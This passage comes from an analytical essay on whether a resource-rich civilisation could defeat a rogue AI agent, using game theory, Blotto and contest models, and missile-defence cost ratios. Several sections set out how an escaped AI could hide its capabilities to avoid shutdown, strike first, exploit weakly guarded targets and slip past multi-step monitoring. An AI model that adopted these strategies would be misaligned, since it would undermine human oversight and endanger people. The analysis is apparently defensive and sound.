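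About 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). That is about 100 years of work for one agent. If the work could be divided perfectly, a rogue able to run only 100 copies would have needed about a year. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, so it is unclear how much of the approach the agents found themselves.

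Defenders could use the same kind of effort to search for flaws in their software before an attacker found them. Mathematics suits large numbers of agents especially well, though, because they can try different ideas and a computer can check their proofs. Extra copies help less when work must be done in order. If a tenth of a task must be done step by step, even 10,000 agents can finish it at most ten times as fast as one. Some defensive work, such as testing a vaccine or persuading a company to shut down its servers, also has to wait for people. If a problem requires an idea that the model cannot produce, more copies of it may not help at all.

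### Whether the defenders' AI would be as good

A rogue agent running a stolen copy of a widely used model would have little or no advantage in skill. Defenders could run far more copies of the same model, and they would soon have better models. The agent's position would get worse with each new release unless it could steal or download newer models.

The premise is weaker if the rogue agent is a lab's newest model and escapes before anyone outside can use it. The lab would still have its own copies, but would have good reason not to trust them to catch the escaped one. It might have to rely on an older model that it knew better. If the older model were a tenth as effective per unit of compute, the defenders' lead over an agent with 160 chips would still be far more than enough under either of Lanchester's laws, provided they could find it. Against an agent that had taken over all of OpenAI's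 compute, their eight-to-one lead would be enough under the square law, which requires about 3.2 to one, but not under the linear law, which requires ten to one. That calculation assumes that all the defenders' compute is ready to use.

Using the new model anyway would restore the defenders' skill but risk their advantage in compute, since whatever made one copy go rogue might affect the others. If defenders held 99 units of compute against the agent's one, and systems running on 50 of the defenders' units joined the agent, the agent would have 51 units and the defenders 49.

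## Whether a majority can copy whatever strategy a minority uses

If the defenders' AI is as good as the rogue agent's and stays loyal, the defenders have a general reason to expect to keep their lead, because they can do 99 times over whatever the agent does with 1% of the world's resources. This argument doesn't require anyone to predict the agent's plan. If the agent makes money by trading shares, the defenders can too, and if it finds a cheaper way to run its software, they can also look for one.

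### Taylor's coalition result

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment theorist, proved a version of this in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, players divide a fixed prize, so one player's gain is a loss to the others. They all choose their moves at once. The division may depend on a fact none of them knows, such as which natural resource will be most valuable. The game is symmetric, meaning players who swap moves also swap shares.

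Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1% of the resources, and humans split the other 99% equally among 99 groups. Each human group chooses its move by the same method as the AI, with the same probabilities if the AI chooses at random. The AI and the human groups are then all in the same position in the game, so all 100 have the same expected share. Since the shares add up to the whole prize, the AI can expect 1% of it and the humans 99%.

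The human groups do not have to coordinate. Taylor thought this was important because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that needed all 99 groups to keep a shared secret would be fragile.

The majority has to divide evenly into groups of the minority's size, because leftover players can lose. Suppose five players each put in a dollar and choose red or blue. Everyone who picks the more popular color loses their dollar, and the players who picked the other color split the lost money. Two players who agree to pick different colors always finish with at least half of the $5, even though three players oppose them. When 99 units face one, no units are left over because the 99 divide evenly into groups of one.

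Taylor pointed out a more serious difficulty, which is that the humans must know how the AI chooses its moves. In the real world, a good move depends on who is making it. If the AI plans to buy the only empty factory next to a power station, 99 other groups cannot all buy it. They would have to copy the reasoning behind the purchase, and Taylor left open how they could.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

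In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examines what it would take for Taylor's conclusion to hold in the real world. He assumes that for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of about the same size has an analogous strategy that captures "a similar amount of flexible influence". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money and computers but not with a planet covered in paperclips. Humans need this flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

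The name "strategy stealing" comes from game theory, and the humans do not literally steal anything. Christiano imagined the aligned AI finding good strategies by the same procedure as its rival, not watching the rival and imitating it. Often the copy is simple, and the aligned AI earns money in the same way but puts it in a different bank account.

He lists eleven ways the assumption could fail.

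| Kind of failure | What could go wrong | Christiano's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment itself | People can build powerful AI but cannot make it want what they want | The most important failure |
| Alignment itself | Institutions with easily measured goals outcompete others | A real problem, but institutions are still weaker than people |
| Unequal access to plans | Later generations have different values | Not a major worry |
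| Unequal access to plans | Simple ideologies persuade people more easily than complicated values | Mixed feelings, but more important than the two kinds of fragility below |
| Unequal access to plans | People spend on the present while the AI spends only on the future | Probably a one-time advantage for the AI |
| Unequal access to plans | Much of humanity's influence comes through simulations of civilizations like ours | Strange, but no obvious reason for copying to fail |
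| Human fragility | The AI threatens people's health or the ecosystems they need | A real liability, though machines have weaknesses too |
| Human fragility | The AI manipulates the people whose wishes an aligned AI follows | People could isolate themselves, but at a high cost |
| Threats and destruction | A minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half | No strong view, but possibly a big deal |
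| Threats and destruction | The AI takes risks with extinction that people would not | Probably not a big deal |
| Lack of coordination | AIs with simple goals form coalitions more easily than people do | Lotteries, voting and fair division should mostly work |

The first failure concerns the Quality premise. If every powerful AI has the goal of making paperclips, then building one is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips.

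Differences in spending can matter even when alignment works. If humans own 99 units but invest only a tenth of them in the long-run future, they invest 9.9 units against the AI's one, so the AI's share of the investment is about 9% instead of 1%. Christiano thinks the majority could recover some of its lost share, for example by taxing savers.

He concludes that the assumption is not really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. Of the 23 readers who gave a probability that he was right about this, only four put it above 50%, and the median was 28%. These readers were self-selected but familiar with the argument.

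### Dividing a prize and destroying it

Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's post, observed that Taylor's argument requires a zero-sum game. To see why, suppose 99 human groups and one agent divide a prize of 100 units equally, and each has a button that destroys the whole prize. The agent demands 50 units and threatens to press its button if the humans refuse.

| What happens | Humans get | Agent gets |
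|---|---|---|
| The agent makes no threat | 99 | 1 |
| The humans give in | 50 | 50 |
| The humans refuse and the agent was bluffing | 99 | 1 |
| The humans refuse and the agent presses the button | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the agent would carry out its threat. The humans get 99 × (1 − *p*) units on average if they refuse and 50 if they give in. Giving in is better for them if *p* is more than 49/99 (just under half). If the agent asks for only 10 units, giving in is better if *p* is more than about 9%.

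The humans have the same button, but it is much less useful to them because they would have to risk 99 units to win at most the agent's one. If every human group copied the threat separately, they would together demand 4,950 units from a prize of 100, and someone would probably press the button. By symmetry, all the players would still have equal expected shares, but those shares might be worth nothing, since the humans get 99 units only if the prize survives.

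The humans might do better by committing never to give in to threats, because the agent would then gain nothing by making them. That would deter an agent that wants to keep its one unit, but not one that does not mind losing it.

People can also threaten to produce less, which would leave a rogue AI less to take. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI so strong that humans cannot escape it. If the humans threaten to produce only enough for their own subsistence, the AI does better by taking only part of their output. The threat works as long as the AI depends on human production, but it would do little against an agent with its own robots, factories and power stations.

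In most conflicts, both sides would also prefer a deal to a fight. Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies a standard bargaining model of war to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Suppose 100 units are at stake, and war would destroy 20 of them and leave the other 80 to the winner. If both sides think the agent has a 10% chance of winning, war is worth 8 units to the agent and 72 to the humans. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives the agent between 8 and 28 units.

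The deal can fail if the humans and the agent disagree about the agent's odds of winning. If the humans give the agent a 1% chance and the agent gives itself 30%, the humans expect 79.2 units from war and the agent expects 24. These add up to 103.2, so no division of 100 units satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure. He also expects trouble when an AI's power is growing, because it may want better terms later and cannot credibly promise to keep the old ones.

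### Harm that falls on only one side

An agent could also gain from attacks that hurt people but not machines, since software does not catch diseases or need food. Suppose an epidemic or war cuts the humans' holdings from 99 units to 49.5 and leaves the agent's one unit intact. The agent's share rises from 1% to 2%. Copying the attack would make things worse for the humans, because a second epidemic would raise the agent's share to nearly 4%. After seven such disasters in all, the agent would hold more than half of what remained.

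Christiano notes that the difference could favor humans instead, because machines depend on complex infrastructure. A power cut might stop an agent while doing only moderate harm to people. An agent that needs human technicians would also hurt itself by making them ill. Such an agent becomes more dangerous in this respect as it acquires machines that can maintain one another, even if its total resources do not grow.

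Human enemies sometimes limit a war by each sparing something the other values. Goldstein doubts this would work as well between humans and AIs, because AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory. He suggests giving AI systems physical territory might make mutual limits easier, though this would also give an unaligned system resources it could use against people.

### The advantage of striking first

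The players in Taylor's game all move at once, but a rogue agent could hide and choose when to attack. Even if the defenders' AI discovered the same plan for a first strike, the defenders could not use it against an enemy they did not know existed. They also could not hide as the agent does, because they might conceal some backup computers but not their cities and farms.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models why a capable AI would hide its abilities. Humans in the model would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable, because it might be misaligned. A misaligned AI gets nothing if they shut it down and *V* if they let it run. Let *η* be the probability that hiding fails and *ζ* the cost of hiding. The AI gains from hiding if

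(1 − *η*) × *V* − *ζ* > 0

If *V* is 100, and hiding fails one time in five and loses the AI 10 whether or not it works, the AI expects to gain 70 by hiding. In this model, a capable AI that shares human goals has the same reason to hide, so discovering that a system has concealed its abilities would not prove that it was hostile.

Fear of shutdown also gives an AI a reason to attack early. In the model in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), humans choose whether to trust an AI or try to stop it, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI has an incentive to fight, the humans will anticipate this and try to stop it, so trust is not stable. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes the situation under today's law as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what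 the other does, although peace would be better for both.

In these models, the humans have a chance to act first, but against a hidden agent they have it only once they detect the agent. The agent also takes a risk by striking first, because a failed strike reveals it to opponents who still hold most of the world's resources.

### Law, consent and scruples

A rogue agent can break into servers, steal money and blackmail people. Defenders may be able to find the same vulnerable servers, but a private company cannot lawfully seize them just to keep the agent out. If the agent has spread to 10,000 machines in forty countries, investigators may need permission from thousands of owners or from many courts. Elected governments also need public consent, and they would struggle to justify closing the banks for a week to remove an agent that had not yet hurt anyone.

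In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that people with good values may refuse to lie, cheat or exploit others even when doing so would help them win. They may also spend time considering whether a strategy is wrong while a less careful rival uses it. Carlsmith therefore thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may be false in important ways. Christiano agrees that strong scruples about how to acquire resources would probably make it false, unless the majority could agree to crush anyone unscrupulous.

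Obeying the law gives defenders some advantages over the agent. A court can order a cloud company to close the agent's account, and the police can ask for help openly. The agent cannot sue a supplier that takes its money and delivers nothing because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, AIs currently have neither legal protections nor legal powers. Governments can also relax the rules in an emergency, so how much the rules hinder defenders depends partly on how fast officials can authorize a response.

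Defenders who relaxed their rules and copied all of a ruthless agent's methods might beat it but lose much of what they were defending. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require restraining certain kinds of competitor a good deal, but warns that the necessary control could become totalitarian or end learning and experiment.

### Human mistakes

Wei Dai, who often writes about AI alignment, objected in the comments on Christiano's post that an aligned AI might be unable to use its rival's strategies because it has to respect its users' wishes. People misunderstand their own goals, overlook valuable resources and fail to follow complicated plans. An AI that defers to them will keep some of these mistakes, while an unaligned AI can devote all its planning ability to its own goal and exploit their errors. Dai compared this to a human playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human may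 see that the opponent is gaining the better position, but can't do anything about it without letting another AI make every decision.

Christiano replied that users need not give such narrow instructions and can instead ask their AI to acquire flexible influence and make sure they stay in control of it. If they understand that other agents are collecting more useful resources, they will want their own AI to collect those resources too. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier descriptions of safe AI had involved much narrower tasks. He suspected Christiano of switching between a narrow meaning when arguing for safety and a broad one when arguing for competitiveness. Christiano said he had meant what users would want on reflection, not just what they currently ask for.

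If his reply is right, copying is possible in principle, but the defenders depend more on having solved alignment. An AI that only carries out plans its users understand will miss some good strategies. An AI that pursues what its users would want on reflection can use those strategies, but its users may be unable to tell whether it has judged their wishes correctly. Christiano also conceded that many people might not try to use aligned AI, and might hand resources to an unaligned system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

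### Stopping the agent instead of copying it

Christiano's most general reply to the eleven failures is that a large majority can stop a minority instead of copying its strategy. If an agent is planning to release a plague, for example, humans can shut down its computers, whereas releasing a plague of their own would not be a sensible response.

Another of Taylor's theorems shows how much a united majority can gain in some games. Suppose 100 players each choose a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who choose the most popular number share the prize. If 51 of them secretly agree to choose the same random number, each outsider has only a one-in-1,000 chance of matching it, so the coalition can expect more than 99.9% of the prize. The coalition must act together and keep its number secret, whereas copying the minority requires no cooperation between groups.

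Others cannot always bargain with the agent instead of cooperating against it. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so they have a reason to agree on limits. Carlsmith contrasts this with "locust-like" agents, which want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible as an end in itself. Such an agent has no reason to accept a limit on growth, so the others have to prevent it from arising or keep it small.

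Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also commented on Christiano's post. He thought humans would probably keep at least 99% of the resources if they started with that much, had solved alignment and were not fighting among themselves. But he was unsure how the world would get into that position. He worried more that people would deploy AI without having solved alignment, in which case he expected the unaligned systems to end up with most of the resources.

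## Why a defender with more can still lose at one point

A large majority can stop a rogue agent only if the majority's extra resources protect the places the agent attacks. The Conversion premise assumes that they do, without using more than the defenders can spare. This premise can fail even when the defenders have far more resources than the agent and are just as skilled, because they have to spread their resources over everything they want to protect, while the agent can put all of its resources into one attack.

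Economists study this problem with contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's spending into its chance of winning. The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the best-known one:

attacker's chance of winning = *a*^*m* / (*a*^*m* + *d*^*m*)

Here *a* is what the attacker spends on a target, and *d* is what the defender spends guarding it. The exponent *m* measures how strongly spending affects the outcome. If *m* is 0, spending makes no difference and each side wins half the time. If *m* is 1, the attacker's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so an attacker outspent two to one wins a third of the time. With *m* = 2 the same attacker wins a fifth of the time, and with *m* = 10 about one time in a thousand.

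When *m* is very large, the contest works like an auction, which the higher bidder always wins. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) surveys these models and concentrates on the lottery and the auction, which differ in how much they leave to luck. Nobody knows the value of *m* for a fight against a rogue AI agent, and it probably varies from target to target.

### One target out of ten thousand

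Suppose the defenders have 1,000 units of resources and a rogue agent has one. If they fought over a single target with *m* = 1, the agent would win about 0.1% of the time. But if the defenders spread their resources evenly over 10,000 equally valuable targets, each target gets only a tenth of a unit. The agent can use its whole unit on any one of them, and its chance of winning there is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

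More generally, if the defenders have *L* times the agent's resources and guard *N* targets evenly, the agent's chance of success at its chosen target is 1/(1 + (*L*/*N*)^*m*). The table shows the results for 10,000 targets.

| Defenders' resources for each unit the agent has | Agent's chance if *m* = 1 | Agent's chance if *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 1% |
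| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% |

The defenders need 10,000 units to match the agent's one unit at every target. A newly escaped agent with one hundred-thousandth of the world's compute would face the odds in the third row only if the defenders used all their compute for defense. If they used 5% of it, their lead would shrink to 5,000 to one, and with *m* = 1 the agent would win two times in three.

With *m* = 1, an agent that needs only one success does better by splitting its unit into 10,000 tiny attacks than by concentrating it on one target. Each attack has about one chance in a thousand, and if the results are independent, at least one almost certainly works. With *m* = 2, each has one chance in a million, and the chance that at least one of the 10,000 works is only about 1%. Most real attacks require some minimum amount of resources, so the lottery formula probably overstates what very small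 ones can do.

### When a single loss is enough

The example assumes that the agent gets what it wants by winning anywhere. This makes it a weakest-link contest, in which the defender must hold every point and the attacker needs to break only one. The term comes from Hirshleifer's 1983 paper *From weakest-link to best-shot*, which is about goods that a whole community shares. The community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides under the weakest-link rule, and as much as its largest contributor provides under the best-shot rule. The attacker in a weakest-link contest has a best-shot problem, because only its best result counts.

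*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) works out how two such opponents would behave. In its model, both can buy as much effort as they like at the same price, but they differ in how much they value winning.

Suppose the outcome on each front is a lottery, and success is worth 100 to the defender and 1 to the attacker. In the solution, the defender outspends the attacker 100 to one on every front. With 10 fronts, the defender holds all of them 91% of the time and comes out 82 ahead on average after paying for the defense. With 100 fronts, it holds them all only 37% of the time and comes out just 0.4 ahead on average, because the defense costs nearly as much as it saves.

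With still more fronts, the defender's expected gain falls to zero, and it sometimes surrenders without spending anything. Clark and Konrad found that this happens even if the defender has an advantage on every front.

A civilization fighting for its survival has more at stake than a company deciding whether to secure an old computer system, so it should be willing to defend more fronts. But an agent that wants to take over the world may also value winning very highly. If both sides valued success equally, two fronts would be enough to reduce the defender's expected gain to zero. The model understates the defender's chances against a small agent, though, because such an agent cannot put in as much effort as it would like.

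The result changes if each front is an auction, where the side that commits more always wins, instead of a lottery, where it only has better odds. Kovenock and Roberson show that the attacker then never attacks more than one front at a time, and picks the front and the size of the attack at random. With the same stakes and 50 fronts, the attacker does nothing half the time and wins half of the attacks it makes. The defender still has to guard every front. On average it loses 25 of the 100 it has at stake to successful attacks and spends another 25 on defense, even though the attacker's average profit is zero.

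### Colonel Blotto

Colonel Blotto, a game that the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921, gives both players fixed budgets, so it is closer to a struggle between a rich civilization and a poor agent. Each player divides a budget among several battlefields without seeing the other's choices. Whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it, and each player tries to win as many as possible.

The richer player can be sure of winning everywhere only if it has as many times the other's budget as there are battlefields. With 10,000 battlefields, a lead of 1,000 to one falls well short. In the solution that Kovenock and Roberson describe, the poorer player can expect to win

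number of battlefields × poorer player's budget / (2 × richer player's budget)

This formula holds as long as the poorer player's budget is more than 2/10,000 of its opponent's. In the example, the formula gives five targets. The agent gets them by ignoring about 99.9% of the targets, attacking around ten chosen at random, and winning half of those fights.

The defenders also allocate their resources randomly, giving some targets almost nothing and others up to twice the average. If they put exactly a tenth of a unit on every target and the agent knew this, it could put slightly more than a tenth on each of nine targets and win all nine. Being unpredictable therefore saves the defenders about four targets.

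In a Blotto game, every battlefield counts equally, which is misleading when some losses are much worse than others. A rich society would hardly be harmed by losing five warehouses out of 10,000, but losing five laboratories that store dangerous viruses might be a catastrophe.

### Choosing what to guard

Defenders can use these differences in value to their advantage. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) analyzes a version of Blotto in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defenses before choosing a target. It shows that the defender no longer needs complicated random strategies and should instead make the attacker's best option as bad as possible.

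Suppose 100 of the 10,000 targets are worth 100 each to the agent, and the other 9,900 are worth 1 each. If the defenders guard everything evenly and *m* is 1, the agent attacks a valuable target and expects to gain 91. If they put all 1,000 units on the 100 valuable targets, each gets ten units, and the agent's chance of winning there falls to 9%. Its expected gain falls to about 9, which is still more than the 1 it would get from an unguarded low-value target, so guarding the low-value targets would be a waste. The defenders should leave them unguarded until they have about 9,900 units.

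Vicki Bier's *Choosing What to Protect* (2005) also found that leaving some targets undefended is often best, even when the defender is unsure what the attacker wants. In her model, guarding one target makes an attack on the others more likely, so guarding it too heavily can leave the defender worse off.

Suppose an attacker cares equally about a small office and a large data center, perhaps because either would bring the same publicity. An attack would succeed 10% of the time at the office and 20% at the data center, so the attacker chooses the data center. Losing the data center would cost $100 million, so the expected loss is $20 million. If the defender relaxes security at the office until attacks there succeed 30% of the time, the attacker goes there instead. Losing the office would cost $10 million, so the expected loss falls to $3 million. Relaxing security at the office would work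 less well against a rogue agent that wanted the data center for its chips.

Governments find it hard to leave places unguarded. Bier describes a US counterterrorism grant program that guaranteed every state at least 0.75% of the money. Wyoming got more per person than New York, and an official in a rural county in Washington State complained of receiving equipment the county would not use. A separate program for the highest-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year.

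Bier also found that as the number of targets grows, a defender can reduce the risk of a successful attack at reasonable cost only if the number of valuable targets stays limited. This complicates the argument from resource superiority, because a richer civilization usually has more to protect. If its resources and its valuable targets both double, each target gets the same protection as before, so growth helps the defender only when resources grow faster than the number of valuable targets.

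Most of what a rogue agent might attack belongs to separate owners. A company that hardens its own servers may just push an attacker toward its neighbor, and if the neighbor does the same, both can spend a lot without reducing the total danger by much. Bier found that one defender in charge of all the targets does better than separate owners because it takes this effect into account.

It is less clear whether defenders should hide how they divide their resources. Hiding helps in the Colonel Blotto game, because a player who knows where the other's forces are can win a battlefield by sending slightly more. In Bier's model, extra defensive spending lowers the attacker's chance of success gradually, so there is no threshold to exploit. The defender does better there by showing its defenses and steering attacks away from what it values most.

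*Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) considers a defender that knows which of its sites are weak when the attacker does not. Spending heavily on a weak site could reveal the weakness to the attacker. In the model in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, stronger defenses can discourage an attacker or lead it to put in more effort to make up for its lower chance of success.

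### Defenses that cover everything

Some defensive spending protects many targets at once. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) considers border defense, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect all sites if they succeed. Software fixes can work the same way, because millions of computers can use a fix once a developer has written it.

Suppose the defenders spend 10 of their 1,000 units on a fix that protects all 10,000 targets as well as 10 units spent on each would, and divide the rest evenly among the targets. With *m* = 1, the agent's chance at its chosen target falls from 91% to about 9%. If they instead spend 100 units on equally efficient shared defenses, it falls to 1%. Protecting each target that well separately would take a million units.

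A fix helps only on the computers where somebody installs it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. A fix for one flaw doesn't protect against another, and a flaw in the shared defense itself could expose every target at once.

Somebody also has to pay for a software fix. The fix is close to a best-shot good, because the community needs only one good version, and Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributors undersupply these goods especially badly. Each of 10,000 companies may wait for another to do the work. Governments and the largest technology companies can avoid this problem by paying for the fix themselves.

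Defenders can also force the attacker to complete many steps. Suppose a rogue agent must complete seven, such as stealing a password, copying itself to a new server and getting control of a bank account. If each step has an independent 90% chance of going unnoticed, the whole attack has a 0.9^7, or about 48%, chance of going unnoticed. If the agent also has a 91% chance of winning at the target and loses whenever someone notices it, its overall chance of success is about 43%. Monitoring that caught 30% of steps instead of 10% would cut the chance of the whole attack going unnoticed to about 8%.

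These numbers depend on the monitors' mistakes being independent. If the same blind spot hides all seven steps, the agent's chance of going unnoticed could be close to 90%. Defenders also have to notice the attack early enough to stop it, and noticing only the last step may be too late. An agent that gets away after being noticed can try again. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one goes completely unnoticed is about 86%.

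Redundancy can similarly shift the advantage to the defender. Suppose any one of ten control centers can run a power grid, so the agent must disable all ten to shut it down. If the agent divides its one unit evenly among them and each center has a tenth of a unit of defense, it wins each fight half the time. It wins all ten about once in a thousand tries, provided that the centers do not share a weakness. If the grid depended on a single center with the same tenth of a unit of defense, the agent could use its whole unit there and would win 91% of the time.

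### When both sides invest more

The contests described so far hold each side's resources fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined what happens as both sides invest more. They argue that the offense-defense balance can change with the amount invested, though writers often describe it as a single ratio, such as three dollars of attack to overcome one dollar of defense. For example, a wall along half a border does little good if an army can walk around it, but a wall twice as long may stop the army completely.

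They built a simple model of the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know about and defenders do not. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *a* of them and the defender finds and fixes *d*, each at random and independently of the other. As long as neither number exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

*a* × (1 − *d*/*N*)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls back to nine if each finds 90, and to zero once the defender has found all 100.

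Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of invasion. In one version, a front has ten points, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through but can fit at most one unit of force there. The defender spreads its army evenly because it does not know where the attack will come. If each side has one unit, the attacker can mass its whole army at one point, and 0.8 units get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With five each, the defender has half a unit at every point, so even a larger attacking army could not break through, because it would need to fit more than one unit at a single point.

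They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they list four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- An attack on a fully covered point almost always fails.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can probably find a point with much thinner coverage.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, but success at one point is enough to do significant harm.

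Missile defense probably does not meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting. On average, one missile in a hundred gets through, so 100 missiles produce one hit and 10,000 produce 100, even though the defender also fires a hundred times as many interceptors. The ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way. The attacker therefore gains whenever both sides expand in proportion, even before counting the cost of missiles and interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defense against drone swarms might do better, since a defending drone could hover near its target and deal with several attackers in turn.

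### A small agent that grows

A rogue agent could pass through the dangerous middle stage without gaining on the defenders. Suppose the world's software has 10,000 flaws. In the first year, the agent has enough resources to find one and the defenders have enough to find 1,000. The defenders' search effort then triples every year, the rate at which the world's stock of AI compute grew in 2025. The table shows how many usable flaws the agent can expect to find each year, assuming that nobody adds new flaws and that each year's search starts afresh.

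| Year | Agent's effort also triples | Agent's effort grows ninefold | Agent's effort triples, but defenders always miss 1% of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

When both sides triple their effort, the defenders keep a 1,000-to-one lead, but the agent still finds more than twice as many usable flaws in the second year as in the first. It finds none from the fourth year on, and even an agent that grows much faster than the defenders eventually stops finding any. But if the defenders always miss 1% of the flaws, the danger rises again after the fourth year, because the agent keeps getting better at searching and the defenders have stopped improving.

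Defenders therefore have a reason to search for flaws as thoroughly as they can while the agent is small. Finding an extra thousand flaws early removes a tenth of the agent's opportunities, however much it later grows. Defenders who wait until attacks become common may still have half their flaws open during the worst years.

The outcome also depends on how similar the two sides' AI systems are. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders benefit when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. An agent running a stolen copy of a model the defenders also use might search much as they do and keep finding flaws they had already fixed. A newer or unusual model would be more likely to find flaws they had missed.

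Murphy and Stone point out that real systems change constantly. Developers add features, suppliers alter their code, and even a repair can introduce a new flaw. Defenders need to find flaws faster than others create them, and they can fall behind even if the agent doesn't grow. AI that writes software faster could make keeping up harder, unless it also writes software with fewer flaws.

Murphy and Stone mainly object that many organizations will not invest as much as Garfinkel and Dafoe's result requires. They describe "trailing-edge organizations" that run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install updates. Some have been safe mainly because skilled human attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI reduces the cost of each attack, so these organizations may become worth attacking before they have any experience that would persuade them to spend more.

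Small businesses would be natural first targets for a rogue agent. An agent too weak to break into a major cloud company could steal money and take over computers from hundreds of small businesses, then use them to attack better-protected targets. The cloud company's large security budget would not stop this early growth unless some of it paid for defenses that the small businesses used.

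## Cost-exchange ratios and what they leave out

Even a defender that guards the right targets spends resources on every attack it stops. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to defeat one unit of attack, divided by what the attacker spends to produce it. If a defender uses a $1 million missile to shoot down a $50,000 drone, the ratio is 20 to one. This ratio is the quantity *c* in the formula for the first four premises. When it is above one, the attacker can add a unit of attack for less than the defender spends to defeat it.

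### Missile defense in the Cold War

American planners were using such ratios by the early 1960s, when they had to decide whether to protect cities against Soviet nuclear missiles. *Damage Limiting* (1964), a study for the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have to fire at American cities to kill half the population. The last column of the table shows each increase in spending divided by the number of extra missiles the Soviets would then need.

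| Total spent on defense | What the money buys | Soviet missiles needed | Cost per extra missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Nothing | 100 | |
| $5.8 billion | Fallout shelters for everyone | 450 | $17 million |
| $15.1 billion | Shelters, and missile and bomber defenses for 15 areas | 620 | $55 million |
| $23.2 billion | The same for 30 areas | 770 | $54 million |
| $35.9 billion | The same for 60 areas | 830 | $212 million |

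If a Soviet missile cost $30 million, the shelters would have a ratio of about 0.6, so the Soviets would spend more to overcome them than the defender spent to build them. The last set of missile defenses would have a ratio of about seven. The program's average of $49 million per extra missile would hide both results, so later writers asked about the cost "at the margin", meaning the cost of the next addition.

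The 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* used similar reasoning. McNamara advised against defending US cities from a heavy Soviet attack because the Soviets would add enough missiles to offset the defense. He was more open to a limited system costing about $4 billion, partly because of China. He thought it might prevent all American deaths if China had no more than 25 missiles, and keep deaths below two million if China had 75. A defense might therefore work against a poor opponent even if a rich one could easily outspend it.

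The best-known version of the test comes from Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control. In 1985 he proposed three conditions for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's research program on missile defense. Any system it produced had to be effective, able to survive attack, and "cost effective at the margin". *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) quotes Nitze's explanation that the defense must be cheap enough that the other side has no incentive to add weapons. Nitze later clarified that the cost comparison should include countermeasures as well as extra missiles.

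Reagan made the test official policy in May 1985, in a directive titled *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative*. He mainly wanted to keep the defenses from starting an arms race, rather than to save money. If every additional Soviet missile cost more than the defense needed to stop it, the Soviets would have a strong reason not to build it.

People disagreed about whether any system could pass the test. One Soviet source claimed that a highly efficient countermeasure would cost only 1–2% as much as the American system, which implies a ratio of between 50 and 100 to one. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued instead that most countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics supposed. Ikle complained in *Memorandum From the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)* that the test was unjustifiably difficult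 because it required a guarantee against attacks "we have only imagined".

### A $35,000 drone and a $3 million interceptor

Drones have made the ratio a practical problem. Between September 2022 and December 2024, Russia launched more than 14,700 one-way attack drones at Ukraine. Most were Shaheds, an Iranian design that can fly about 2,000 kilometers and explodes on impact. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the price of a Shahed at about $35,000. A PAC-3, an interceptor for the American Patriot system, cost more than $3 million, or about 86 times as much.

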